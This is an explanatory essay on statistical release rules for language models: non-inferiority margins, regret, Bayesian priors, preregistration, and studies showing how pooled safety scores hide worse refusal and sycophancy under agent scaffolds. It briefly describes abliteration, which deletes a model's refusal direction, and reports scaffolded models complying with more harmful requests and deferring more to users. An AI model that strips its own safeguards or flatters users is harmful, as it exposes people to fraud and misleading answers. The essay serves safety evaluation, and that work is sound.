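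The interval rule does much better when only mistaken releases are counted, with a maximum regret of about 0.003 pp compared with 0.07 pp for the simple rule. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether harm from a bad release should count more than an equal loss from holding back a good one. Manski weights them equally because the break-even point already expresses both in the same units, whereas a precautionary developer would give the harm more weight.

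Regret can also determine the size of a trial. In a trial of 1,939 melanoma patients, surgeons compared lymph node removal with monitoring. They had designed the trial to have a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which Manski interprets as accepting a regret of 0.85 points. He and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit, allowing for the swelling that surgery can cause.

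Setting the limit on regret takes as much care as setting a margin. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, suggest setting it equal to the smallest clinically meaningful difference. That would be far too lenient for a release. If the break-even point and the limit were both 1 pp, a developer could always ship candidates that were 1.9 pp worse and stay within the limit.

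### Bayesian rules that keep a margin

Some Bayesian methods use a prior but still compare the result with a margin instead of calculating losses. The psychologist John Kruschke popularised the region of practical equivalence, a range of differences around zero that the researcher regards as negligible. If the interval containing the most probable 95% of values lies entirely inside the region, the researcher accepts that there is practically no difference. If it lies entirely outside, the researcher concludes that there is a difference. Otherwise, the researcher withholds judgement. With a flat prior, this interval is nearly the same as the ordinary 95% confidence interval. For a region of 1 pp either side of zero, the 10,000-prompt test (0.35 to 0.85 pp) shows practical equivalence, and the 1,000-prompt test (−0.18 to 1.38 pp) is undecided.

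Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, used such a region to study whether emotional stories influence models that decide on loans, medical triage and grading. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 when the rules required 680. The researchers added either a story of hardship or an unrelated passage of equal length, and compared how often the models approved the application. Across eight models, the interval for the difference in approval rates was −1.7 to 1.4 pp, well inside the region of ±3 pp. In a smaller follow-up with immigration cases, the stories shifted decisions by 0.8 pp, which was statistically detectable but still inside the region. For loans, a shift of 3 pp would change 30 decisions in a thousand, and some lenders would not consider that negligible.

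Another approach, *AgentAssay*'s alternative rule, bases the verdict on the probability that the worsening exceeds the margin. With a flat prior and paired data, this probability is about 16% for 1,000 prompts and 0.08% for 10,000.

Any cut-off for this probability implies a judgment about how the losses from the two errors compare. If every wrong release caused one fixed loss and every wrong refusal another, a 5% cut-off would be right only if the loss from a wrong release were 19 times the loss from a wrong refusal. The cut-off also doesn't depend on how far the worsening might exceed the margin. A model with a 4% chance of a 10 pp worsening would pass, while one with a 6% chance of exceeding the margin by 0.01 pp would not.

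### Losses that are hard to state

Critics reply that nobody knows B or k. To work out a break-even point, a developer has to express better answers, lower costs and help with fraud in the same units. Supporters answer that anyone who sets a margin already makes this comparison, and that it is better to make it openly. Weighing expected losses also lets developers consider several outcomes together, which separate tests don't. Manski gives the example of trials of the blood thinner warfarin, in which strokes were the main outcome and serious bleeding was a secondary one, although both matter to the patient.

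Still, an expected-loss rule is easier to manipulate. Suppose the developer's honest break-even point is 0.5 pp and the 10,000-prompt test shows a worsening of 0.6 pp. The developer could ship by raising the break-even point to just over 0.6 pp, whereas under the interval rule it would have to raise the margin to more than 0.81 pp. Arguments over the value of a model's benefits could easily shift the break-even point by 0.1 pp, so it needs to be recorded before the test, just as a margin does.

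### Private priors and certified decisions

The developer can also influence the result by choosing the prior. The table shows the expected worsening under three priors, two of which are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp. The break-even point is 1 pp.

| Belief before the test | Expected worsening after 1,000 prompts | After 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.60 pp, ship | 0.60 pp, ship |
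| Probably no change (centred on 0) | 0.37 pp, ship | 0.56 pp, ship |
| Probably much worse (centred on 2 pp) | 1.15 pp, keep | 0.68 pp, ship |

With 1,000 prompts, a pessimistic regulator and an optimistic developer could disagree about the same data, but data from 10,000 prompts would outweigh either belief. Tanboga therefore recommends repeating the analysis with sceptical, optimistic and pessimistic priors and trusting a verdict that all of them support. In Tanboga's guide, a pessimistic prior must leave at least a 15% chance that the treatment is beneficial. With any normal prior that meets this condition, the expected worsening would be at most about 0.66 pp, which is too small to reverse the 1,000-prompt verdict. The check may therefore reassure a developer without satisfying a regulator who has good reason to expect harm.

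The economics paper *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) shows how to recommend a decision without requiring people to agree on a prior. An analyst recommends an action together with an upper limit on its loss, and guarantees that the limit will hold at least 95% of the time. One way to do this is to take a 95% confidence set, find the worst loss each action could cause within it, and choose the action whose worst loss is smallest. Andrews and Chen prove that, for any recommendation with this guarantee, there is a confidence set for which this procedure gives a limit at least as low.

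The result is useful to someone who has a safe default with a known loss, such as keeping the current model. In the running example, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the worsening is 0.81 pp with 10,000 prompts. This is below the break-even point, so the guarantee supports shipping. With 1,000 prompts the bound is 1.26 pp, so the developer keeps the current model. The interval rule leads to the same actions when an inconclusive result means no release. The rule can therefore be justified by losses, but only for a decision-maker who wants protection against the worst case rather than the best average result.

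The decision-maker can calculate how large the expected loss could be under this protection. Suppose the default has a loss of C, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the worst possible loss). Andrews and Chen show that someone who follows the recommendation only when its limit on loss is no higher than C has an expected loss of at most C + α(1 − C), where α is the guarantee's error rate. If C is 0.4 and α is 5%, the expected loss is at most 0.43.

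### Catastrophic losses

That bound is less reassuring if the worst possible loss is a catastrophe, because even 3% of a catastrophic loss adds a lot to the expected loss. The simple expected-loss rule is also less reliable in this case, because it assumes that the tenth percentage point of worsening does no more damage than the first.

If losses rise faster beyond the break-even point, the decision depends on the width of the interval as well as the expected worsening. Suppose each percentage point of worsening beyond 1 pp counts r times as much as a percentage point below it. With the flat prior, shipping after the 1,000-prompt test is better only if r is less than about 13. After the 10,000-prompt test, shipping is better even if r is 10,000. A developer who thought r was 20 would keep the current model after the small test and ship the new one after the large test, although the expected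 worsening is the same in both.

The calculation is still unreliable when rare, extreme harms could dominate the expected loss. If releasing a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster whose harm is 1,000 times as large as the model's benefits, the expected harm cancels those benefits. A test of harmful compliance does not measure that chance, so the expected loss would depend mostly on a guess.

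Andrews and Chen use e-values, an alternative to p-values, to extend their result to losses with no maximum. The new guarantee is that the actual loss divided by the stated limit averages at most 1. The further losses are above the limit, the rarer they must be, whereas the 95% guarantee doesn't restrict how large the loss can be in the remaining 5% of cases. The analyst still needs data that bear on extreme losses.

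## How the margin is chosen and fixed in advance

All four rules depend on a number that no safety test can supply. The non-inferiority rule needs a margin, *AgentAssay*'s rule needs a minimum drop, and the expected-loss rule needs a break-even point. A precautionary developer who allows no worsening has set the number at zero.

Sceptics think that giving reasons for a margin only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. If a developer defends a margin of one percentage point by saying it would accept 10,000 more harmful answers, it has to defend the 10,000. Supporters of margins admit this, but reply that a regulator or a victim of fraud can argue about 10,000 harmful answers, while hardly anyone has a view on one percentage point of harmful compliance. Outsiders can also check parts of the reasoning, such as the expected number of requests. How well these replies succeed depends on how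 the developer chose the margin.

### Extra harm at the expected volume

The most direct method is to multiply the difference in rates by the number of harmful requests the model will receive. In the running example, a difference of 0.6 pp over a million harmful requests means 6,000 more harmful answers, with a 90% interval of 3,900 to 8,100. To set a margin, the developer divides the largest acceptable number of extra harmful answers by the expected number of harmful requests.

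The table does this for a limit of 10,000 extra harmful answers. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power if the models are equally safe and 1.6% of answers change.

| Harmful requests while the model is in service | Margin | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 pp | 990 |
| 10 million | 0.1 pp | about 99,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 pp | about 9.9 million |

If the limit on total harm is fixed, the margin must shrink as use grows, until testing it would take more prompts than any developer could write. The developer then has to accept more harm or monitor for harm in real use.

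The method also relies on a forecast of harmful requests, and a developer who forecasts few gets a wide margin. It counts every harmful answer equally, so a developer who cares about severity needs a separate, smaller margin for the worst kinds of answer.

### Absolute and relative margins

A margin can be absolute, set in percentage points, or relative, set as a share of the current model's rate. The same absolute margin corresponds to different relative margins when baselines differ, for example 2% for ordinary harmful requests and 30% for deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. In the table, 1.6% of answers are assumed to change at the lower baseline and 17% at the higher one.

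| Margin | Baseline | Candidate's rate must be below | Extra harmful answers per million requests | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 2% | 3% | 10,000 | 990 |
| 1 pp | 30% | 31% | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| 10% of baseline | 2% | 2.2% | 2,000 | 24,700 |
| 10% of baseline | 30% | 33% | 30,000 | 1,170 |

The absolute margin allows the lower rate to grow by half but the higher one by only a thirtieth. The relative margin allows fifteen times as many extra harmful answers at the higher rate, where the model is already much worse, as at the lower one. An absolute margin makes more sense if the aim is to limit the number of people harmed, while a relative margin suits harms that ought to stay rare. A developer who wants both protections can use whichever margin is smaller at each baseline.

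A relative margin is also uncertain because the baseline is uncertain. A rate of 2.0% measured on 10,000 prompts has a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%, so a margin of one tenth of the baseline could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.23 percentage points. The developer can avoid this by using earlier results for the current model to convert the margin into percentage points before the test.

### A share of a safeguard's benefit

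Drug regulators base the margin on the benefit of the existing treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two quantities, M1 and M2. M1 is the benefit over a placebo that the trial's designers can safely attribute to the existing drug, usually the cautious end of a confidence interval from earlier trials. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by M1 may be no better than a placebo. M2 is the part of that benefit that doctors are willing to give up, and is used as the margin. In trials of heart drugs, M2 is often half of M1.

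For a language model, the counterpart of the placebo is the same model without its safeguard. Suppose the current model answers 12% of harmful requests without its filter and 2% with it, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 12 pp. M1 is then 8 pp, and a margin of half M1 is 4 pp. A candidate could answer almost 6% of harmful requests, nearly three times the current rate, and stay within that margin.

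The better the safeguard works, the more harm this method allows. A safeguard that reduced harmful compliance by 80 pp would give a margin of 40 pp. To avoid this, the developer would have to require keeping 95% or 99% of the benefit, and the method provides no basis for choosing between those figures. It also assumes that the safeguard still works as well as it did when it was measured, which is doubtful when attackers keep looking for ways round it.

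Measuring the benefit of a model's own tendency to refuse is harder still, because it requires a version of the model that differs only in that tendency. Abliteration, a technique that reduces refusals by deleting the associated internal direction from a model's weights, can also change other behavior. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models with their abliterated versions on 21,600 predictions of whether a share price would rise or fall. No version refused the task, but the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 pp for one model and 7.4 pp for the other. A comparison with an abliterated model may therefore measure more than the benefit of refusing.

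### The spread between runs or raters

Some evaluators treat a difference as unimportant if it is no larger than ordinary variation. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021) tested whether automated scores for summaries agree with human experts equally well after translation into seven languages. They wrote that they "lack a strong prior for choosing a relevant margin" and tried three. One was a flat 0.05 difference in correlation. The other two were based on how much the correlation varied from expert to expert.

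| Margin | Equivalent before correction for multiple tests | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 0.05 | 56% | 31% |
| Standard deviation between experts | 17% | 8% |
| Largest difference between experts | 42% | 28% |

The expert-based margins still require a choice between the standard deviation and the largest difference, though they look less arbitrary than a margin of 0.05. Using the largest difference instead of the standard deviation more than doubles the share of equivalent results. Expert-based margins also make equivalence easier to establish when measurement is poor, because raters who disagree more produce a wider margin.

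Basing the margin on the variation between repeated runs has the same problem. Suppose two runs of the same model differed on 1.6% of prompts, as the two models in the running example do. The difference between their rates would have a standard deviation of 0.126 pp on 10,000 prompts and 0.40 pp on 1,000. A margin of two standard deviations would be 0.25 pp on the larger test and 0.8 pp on the smaller one, so a developer could triple its margin by running fewer prompts. Variation between runs is useful for planning a test because it shows which differences the test can detect, but it doesn't show which differences matter.

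### The people affected, and convention

Medical researchers sometimes ask patients for the smallest change they would care about. This is harder for harmful compliance, because most fraud victims are not the users who benefit from the model, and nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A developer could convene a panel to speak for them. The result would depend on how the question was worded, since "0.6 percentage points (pp)", "30% more" and "6,000 more harmful answers" all describe the same change. It would also depend on how the developer combined the members' answers. If five members would accept at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2 pp, the median is 0.5 pp, the average is 0.8 pp and the strictest limit is 0.2 pp.

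The easiest option is a round number from other studies, such as the 2 pp margin used in *Safety Under Scaffolding* and Singh's audit. A conventional margin has the advantage that nobody tailored it to the data. But if 2% of answers are harmful at baseline, a 2 pp margin would let that rate almost double.

Applied to the running example, these methods give every possible verdict:

| Basis | Assumption | Margin | 10,000 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
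|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra harm | 10,000 more answers in 1 million requests | 1 pp | Ship | Inconclusive |
| Extra harm | 10,000 more answers in 10 million requests | 0.1 pp | Do not ship | Inconclusive |
| Relative rise | 10% of a 2% baseline | 0.2 pp | Do not ship | Inconclusive |
| Safeguard's benefit | Give up half of 8 pp | 4 pp | Ship | Ship |
| Safeguard's benefit | Give up 5% of 8 pp | 0.4 pp | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
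| Spread between runs | Two standard deviations | 0.25 or 0.8 pp | Do not ship | Inconclusive |
| Panel | Median view | 0.5 pp | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Convention | Same as other studies | 2 pp | Ship | Ship |

The sceptics are therefore right that having a reason for a margin does not rule out every other margin. Some reasons are still better than others. Expected extra harm is the only basis in the table that takes the consequences of shipping into account, and outsiders can dispute its assumptions. The others are more useful as checks. For example, a margin larger than the whole benefit of a safeguard is too wide, and one smaller than the variation between runs will need a larger test.

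A well-chosen margin doesn't help if the measure misses the difference being tested. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score translated documents, some of them stitched together from the output of different systems. The margin was 3 points on a 100-point scale. The stitched documents scored 1.0 point higher on average, with a 90% interval of −0.04 to 2.05. Because this interval lies within the margin, the two kinds of document counted as equivalent. But the scores missed a difference that other readers could see. When shown matched passages side by side and asked which was the work of a single translator, these readers chose correctly 87.3% of the time.

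### How far the verdict depends on the margin

A small change in the margin can change many verdicts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compared five ways of choosing which experts process each piece of text in a small mixture-of-experts model. They measured each design by its loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text. With a margin of 0.02, five of the ten pairs of designs were equivalent. With a margin of 0.03, all ten pairs were equivalent, although six of them had a detectable difference in loss.

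Ternovtsii and Bilak use 0.03 as their main margin and justify it with two of their own results. Two training runs of the same design differed by 0.013, and a standard design outside the five beat the best of them by 0.033. The second result supports the margin less than they suggest, because the 90% interval for that advantage runs from 0.025 to 0.041. The interval includes 0.03, so the data do not show that even the standard design beats the best of the five by more than the margin.

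One of the ten equivalent pairs is also borderline. Its interval ends at 0.030, exactly on the margin, and one of two alternative calculations puts the end at 0.031. Ternovtsii and Bilak count the pair as equivalent both times. If the interval had to end below the margin, only nine pairs would clearly qualify.

The same sensitivity appears when a threshold marks the smallest effect worth acting on. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested how often 25 AI judges changed their verdicts on four tasks when someone reworded their instructions. They subtracted the changes that occurred when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence, 5.7 for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Coherence and fact-checking cleared a threshold of 2 points. A rough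 calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that all four tasks would have cleared a threshold of 1 point, and only coherence a threshold of 3.

An evaluator can limit this problem by publishing the interval so readers can apply their own margins. After the 10,000-prompt test, for example, everyone with a margin above 0.81 pp would ship and everyone with a margin below 0.39 pp would not, so people who disagree about the margin may still agree about the verdict. The developer still has to commit to one margin beforehand.

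### What a registration contains

A registration should settle every choice that could change the verdict once the results are known. A short one for the 10,000-prompt test could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Harmful-compliance rate of the candidate minus that of the current model, in percentage points |
| Judge | One named version of a grading model, with fixed instructions and settings; two people check 500 answers |
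| Prompts | 10,000 harmful requests in a stored file, none of them used to train either model |
| Unit of analysis | The prompt, with one answer from each model |
| Unusable answers | Run again once, then count as harmful |
| Margin and reason | 1 pp, because the developer expects a million harmful requests and accepts fewer than 10,000 extra harmful answers |
| Interval | 90% interval for the paired difference, 1.645 standard errors either side |
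| Sample size | 10,000, for a 94% chance of release if the candidate is 0.6 pp worse and 1.6% of answers change |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after all 10,000 prompts |
| Several tests | No correction, because no other measure affects this decision |
| Verdicts | Ship if the interval ends below 1 pp; do not ship if it starts above 1 pp; otherwise inconclusive |
| Default action | Keep the current model |

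An outside service can hold the registration. The developer can register the prompts and analysis code as hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the files.

The registration should record how the evaluator accesses the judge, as well as the judge's version and exact instructions, because the access method can affect how consistently the judge answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues put the same yes-or-no questions to Claude Haiku 4.5 twice. The model repeated its answer every time when they called it directly, but only 91% of the time when they sent the questions in batches through an agent harness.

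Different judges can also give different verdicts. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two ways of helping a model answer questions about 24 research papers. One searched the papers for relevant passages, and the other let the model browse a wiki that a model had compiled from them. Cochran predicted that, for simple factual questions, answers based on search would be at least as well grounded in the sources as answers based on the wiki. The prediction passed, but the second of two AI judges' scores alone would have refuted it. Cochran had registered a rule for such disagreement: if the judges' scores differed by more than 2 points out of 10 on any criterion, the analysis would use their average.

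Cochran also registered names for intermediate results. The prediction would be "supported" if the wiki beat search by at least 2 points on each of two measures of how well answers combined several papers, "weakly supported" if both differences were positive but at least one was below 2 points, and "refuted" if either was negative. The result was "weakly supported". These verdicts use average scores on four questions and ignore the intervals, so "weakly supported" could reflect a small advantage or too few questions.

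The stopping rule prevents a developer from testing until it gets the answer it wants. If the candidate were worse by exactly the margin, checking after every 1,000 prompts and stopping at the first favourable interval would raise the risk of wrongly shipping it from 5% to roughly 17%.

Whether the developer needs to correct for multiple tests depends on how it combines their results. If the candidate has to pass on all of ten measures, the risk of wrongly shipping it stays at most 5% without any correction. But if a "do not ship" on any one measure blocks the candidate, the risk of blocking an acceptable one could reach 40%, so the blocking tests need a stricter error rate. Requiring a pass on all ten also means planning for more prompts, because if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, an equally safe candidate passes them all only 11% of the time.

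### How registrations have fared

Some registrations leave out the margin. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, tested whether giving a speech-recognition model names and local vocabulary would help it transcribe old interview tapes. They registered their hypotheses and a hash of the analysis code, but no margin. For one model, the typical change in the word error rate was 0.6 percentage points for the worse, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.0. If they had registered a margin of 1.5 points, they could have concluded that the extra information made no practical difference. Without one, they could report only that they had detected no change, and they acknowledge that any reading of the interval as a limit on the effect is post hoc. When they later reran the transcription, the results varied by more than the differences they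 had measured, so an interval based on one run per tape may be too narrow.

Before their full experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues registered their measures, their calculations, and a rule that an effect exists if its interval excludes zero. They added the 2-point threshold after seeing the first judge's results, and describe it as "declared" instead of pre-registered. The timing matters because a threshold of 1 or 3 points would probably have changed how many tasks cleared it. They added the correction for four tests at about the same stage, but it made their conclusions more cautious, since the task of choosing the better response would also have cleared the threshold without it.

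A threshold fixed in advance can turn out to be useless. Fafuła expected abliterated models to make fewer predictions with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less, but such predictions made up at most 0.2% of the total for every model, so there was almost nothing to compare. Fafuła then tried a cut-off of 0.60, and one of the two models made more predictions at or below it after abliteration, not fewer. A few hundred trial predictions from the same models would probably have revealed the problem before registration.

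Fafuła had also promised to fix a list of doubt-expressing words before the experiment, but did so only afterwards. For the same model, abliteration reduced measured doubt when the list was limited to words of uncertainty, but increased it when a longer list included words such as "although". Someone who chose the list after seeing the data could therefore have chosen the result. Fafuła discloses both departures, labels the later analyses exploratory and reports the results for each version of the list.

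Deviations in timing can be less serious. Cochran had promised not to start either system until the registration was complete, but started the wiki system 77 minutes early, so someone could have seen its answers while the plan could still be changed. However, Cochran had fixed the questions and scoring criteria 43 hours before starting the wiki system, and the judges did not begin scoring until 44 minutes after the registration, which left little opportunity to adapt the plan to the results.

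A registered criterion must also be applied when the result fails to meet it. Kim and colleagues planned to compare how translation systems rank on coherent documents and on stitched ones. They required the lower end of the interval for a standard measure of agreement to reach 0.667, a conventional threshold. The measured agreement was 0.778, but the interval started at 0.539, so the data did not establish sufficient agreement. They acknowledge this in a footnote and refer readers to a different analysis, but in the abstract they describe the rankings as statistically equivalent.

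These cases are known because the researchers published dates, code or intervals that let outsiders compare the plan with the result. A developer that keeps its plan private could make the same changes without anyone noticing.

### What official and reporting standards ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a margin. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to define and justify criteria for acceptable risk and apply them with a "safety margin". This is a distance the developer keeps from an unacceptable level of risk, to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It makes a release rule stricter, whereas a non-inferiority margin makes one more lenient. The Code leaves the size of the safety margin to the developer. It also relaxes some requirements for a model that is similarly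 safe to one already assessed, or safer, so someone still has to decide which differences are negligible.

STREAM (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which results would have overturned their conclusion about a model's capabilities and whether they registered this beforehand. A reader can then see whether the test could have led to a different decision.

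NIST AI 800-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology first published as a draft in January 2026, gives voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. It advises evaluators to define their objectives before choosing a benchmark and to report the uncertainty of their results. Readers can then compare the resulting interval with a margin, but neither this guidance nor the other two documents set a figure for how much worse a new model may be than the one it replaces.

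## Whether a difference below the margin stays small in use

A margin applies to a test's result, which is usually an average over many kinds of prompt, scored by one judge and compared with one earlier model. Supporters of the non-inferiority rule think an average difference below the margin is a good enough reason to ship. Critics reply that a small average difference is compatible with a large decline on one subject, a scoring error, a few disastrous answers or a long series of small declines.

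### What a pooled average can hide

The best data on this come from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the study of how safety scores change when a model works inside other software. David Gringras of Harvard University tested models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on four benchmarks:

- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages that tempt a model to rely on social stereotypes.
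- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy benchmark has 500 opinion questions in which the user hints at the answer they want.
- XSTest/OR-Bench has 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

Each model answered both directly and inside three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results. The analysis covers 60,112 scored responses.

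Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points, which he calls "the smallest difference that we think could plausibly affect a deployment decision". He adds that it is smaller than the gap between the best and worst models on any of the benchmarks. The quoted reason is little more than the definition of a margin. The comparison shows how small the margin is relative to the gaps between models, but it is not evidence about harm.

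With ReAct, the share of safe answers fell by 0.8 pp, or one additional unsafe answer in about 133. This fall was statistically significant but equivalent within the margin. The significance depends on including Claude Opus 4.6, the main model Gringras used to build the test software. When that model is excluded from the analysis, the fall is 0.5 pp and p rises from 0.017 to 0.16.

The multi-agent scaffold also lowered the pooled score by 0.8 pp and was equivalent. The results for each benchmark look very different. The table gives the change in the share of safe answers in percentage points, so a negative number means fewer safe answers. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for the 95% interval on the pooled map-reduce result.

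| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 (−0.72 to 0.31) | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Sycophancy | 0.28 (−1.13 to 1.70) | 2.06 (0.85 to 3.31) | 0.24 (−1.54 to 2.07) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.63 (−0.06 to 1.29) | 4.13 (3.20 to 5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | −0.48 (−1.24 to 0.28) | 6.68 (5.04 to 8.35) |
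| Pooled | −0.8 (−1.19 to −0.30) | −0.8 (−1.37 to −0.28) | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Four of the 12 benchmark comparisons are equivalent within 2 pp. That count makes the scaffolds look worse than they are, because four of the other eight fail only because the scaffold may be, or is, more than 2 pp better. In the remaining four, every value in the interval is a worsening of more than 2 pp. Two of these, ReAct on XSTest/OR-Bench and multi-agent on BBQ, involve scaffolds that passed when their results were pooled.

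The pooled change is roughly the average change across the four benchmarks, weighted by their number of questions. For the multi-agent scaffold, gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of the loss on BBQ. If the study had used twice as many BBQ questions, the pooled fall would have been about 2.4 pp, which is outside the margin. The finding of equivalence therefore depends on the relative sizes of the benchmarks, which may not match how people use the models.

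Even the result for one benchmark can mix different kinds of error. Most of the multi-agent loss on BBQ came from errors other than prejudiced answers. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage contained the answer, but rose slightly where the right answer was that the passage does not say. In a related experiment, instructions to look hard for bias made models answer "cannot be determined" much more often when the passage did give the answer. A developer worried about stereotypes might accept such errors more readily than one whose users need correct answers.

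The improvement on XSTest/OR-Bench under map-reduce is more worrying, because harmless requests make up three quarters of that benchmark. GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of the harmless requests, down from 57.1%, which raised its score. But Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of the harmful requests, down from 94.4%. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have seen an improvement in safety.

Averaging over models hides even larger differences. Under map-reduce, the pooled sycophancy score barely changed, but the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% (16.8 pp), while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8% (18.8 pp). This may be partly because Opus copied the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions about twice as often as Llama 4 did. Answers were more sycophantic when the sub-questions included these details, but Gringras looked for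 the pattern after seeing the results and does not claim that it is the cause.

In an earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he calls the pooled equivalence of the multi-agent scaffold "misleading". He also estimates how reliably an overall safety score would distinguish the models if the benchmarks and scaffolds changed. The estimate in the latest version is 0.25 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. He concludes that nobody should base a release decision on a single combined score.

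A developer comparing only two models still averages over subjects. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 prompts in the running example concern medical fraud, and all 60 of the additional harmful answers come from them. The rate of harmful answers then rises by 12 pp on medical fraud and stays the same on everything else. The interval for the overall increase is still 0.39 to 0.81 pp, so the candidate passes a margin of 1 pp. If medical fraud makes up 20% of harmful requests in real use, instead of 5% as in the test, the average increase in use will be 2.4 pp.

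The average is still the right measure if the prompts match real use and every harmful answer does equal damage. In that case, sixty extra harmful answers about medical fraud are no worse than sixty spread over many subjects. Few developers can be confident that both conditions hold.

### Errors that a narrow interval does not cover

A confidence interval covers only chance variation, such as the choice of prompts, and doesn't show how much the result would change under a different scoring method. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras measured part of that change by giving five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

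| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

These differences are between about two and ten times the 2 pp margin. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring method. They don't show that models behave more safely when they answer in their own words. On a fifth benchmark, about facts of AI, the difference was only −1.0 pp, but with ten questions its interval ran from −16 to 15 pp.

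Changing the question format can reverse a comparison between two models because it doesn't move every model's score by the same amount. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% in multiple-choice form and 60.0% in open-ended form, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% and 75.0%. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.2 would therefore look like an improvement of 15 pp in multiple-choice form and a worsening of 15 pp in open-ended form. There were only 70 sycophancy questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a reversal of that size.

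The map-reduce results show how a measurement problem can look like a change in behaviour. The scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question, so the model worked on the sub-questions without them. When Gringras restored the options on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. Someone who deploys this scaffold will still get the lower scores, but they are partly due to the missing options.

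Simple software errors can have even larger effects. One scoring program in the study counted the word "I" at the start of an answer as choosing option I. Correcting this error reduced the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 pp to 15 pp. Gringras found it by reading the answers; his planned checks of alternative analyses had not detected it. The multiple-choice score on BBQ was also revised, from 83.0% in the earlier post to 94.3% in the October 2026 version of the study, a change of more than five times the margin.

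Other evaluators have had similar problems. The post describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how their software read the answers and the maximum answer length it allowed.

More prompts don't help with errors like these. The observed difference is the sum of three parts:

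observed difference = true difference + scoring error + chance error

Adding prompts reduces only the chance error. Suppose the judge in the running example catches 90% of the current model's harmful answers but only 60% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate's are more carefully worded. The observed rates of 2.0% and 2.6% would then mean true rates of about 2.2% and 4.3%, a worsening of 2.1 pp. Using 100,000 prompts would narrow the 90% interval to between 0.53 and 0.67 pp, making the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

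A judge that makes the same errors with both models can also understate the difference between them. If it misses a quarter of the harmful answers from each, the observed difference is three quarters of the true one. Correcting for this raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 pp and changes the interval from 0.39–0.81 pp to 0.52–1.08 pp, so the verdict at a margin of 1 pp changes from "ship" to "inconclusive".

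Medical statisticians call this weakness a lack of assay sensitivity, meaning that the trial cannot tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. *Through the looking glass* explains that such a trial will probably fail to show that a new drug is better, but may well show that it is non-inferior. A careless test therefore hurts a company claiming an improvement but helps one claiming no harm. The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group where possible, to check that the trial can detect a known difference.

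A developer can estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses by hiding 100 known ones among those it scores. If the judge flags 75 of them, it probably misses about a quarter of such answers. The hidden answers should resemble the candidate's own, since a judge may easily catch crude examples and miss subtle ones.

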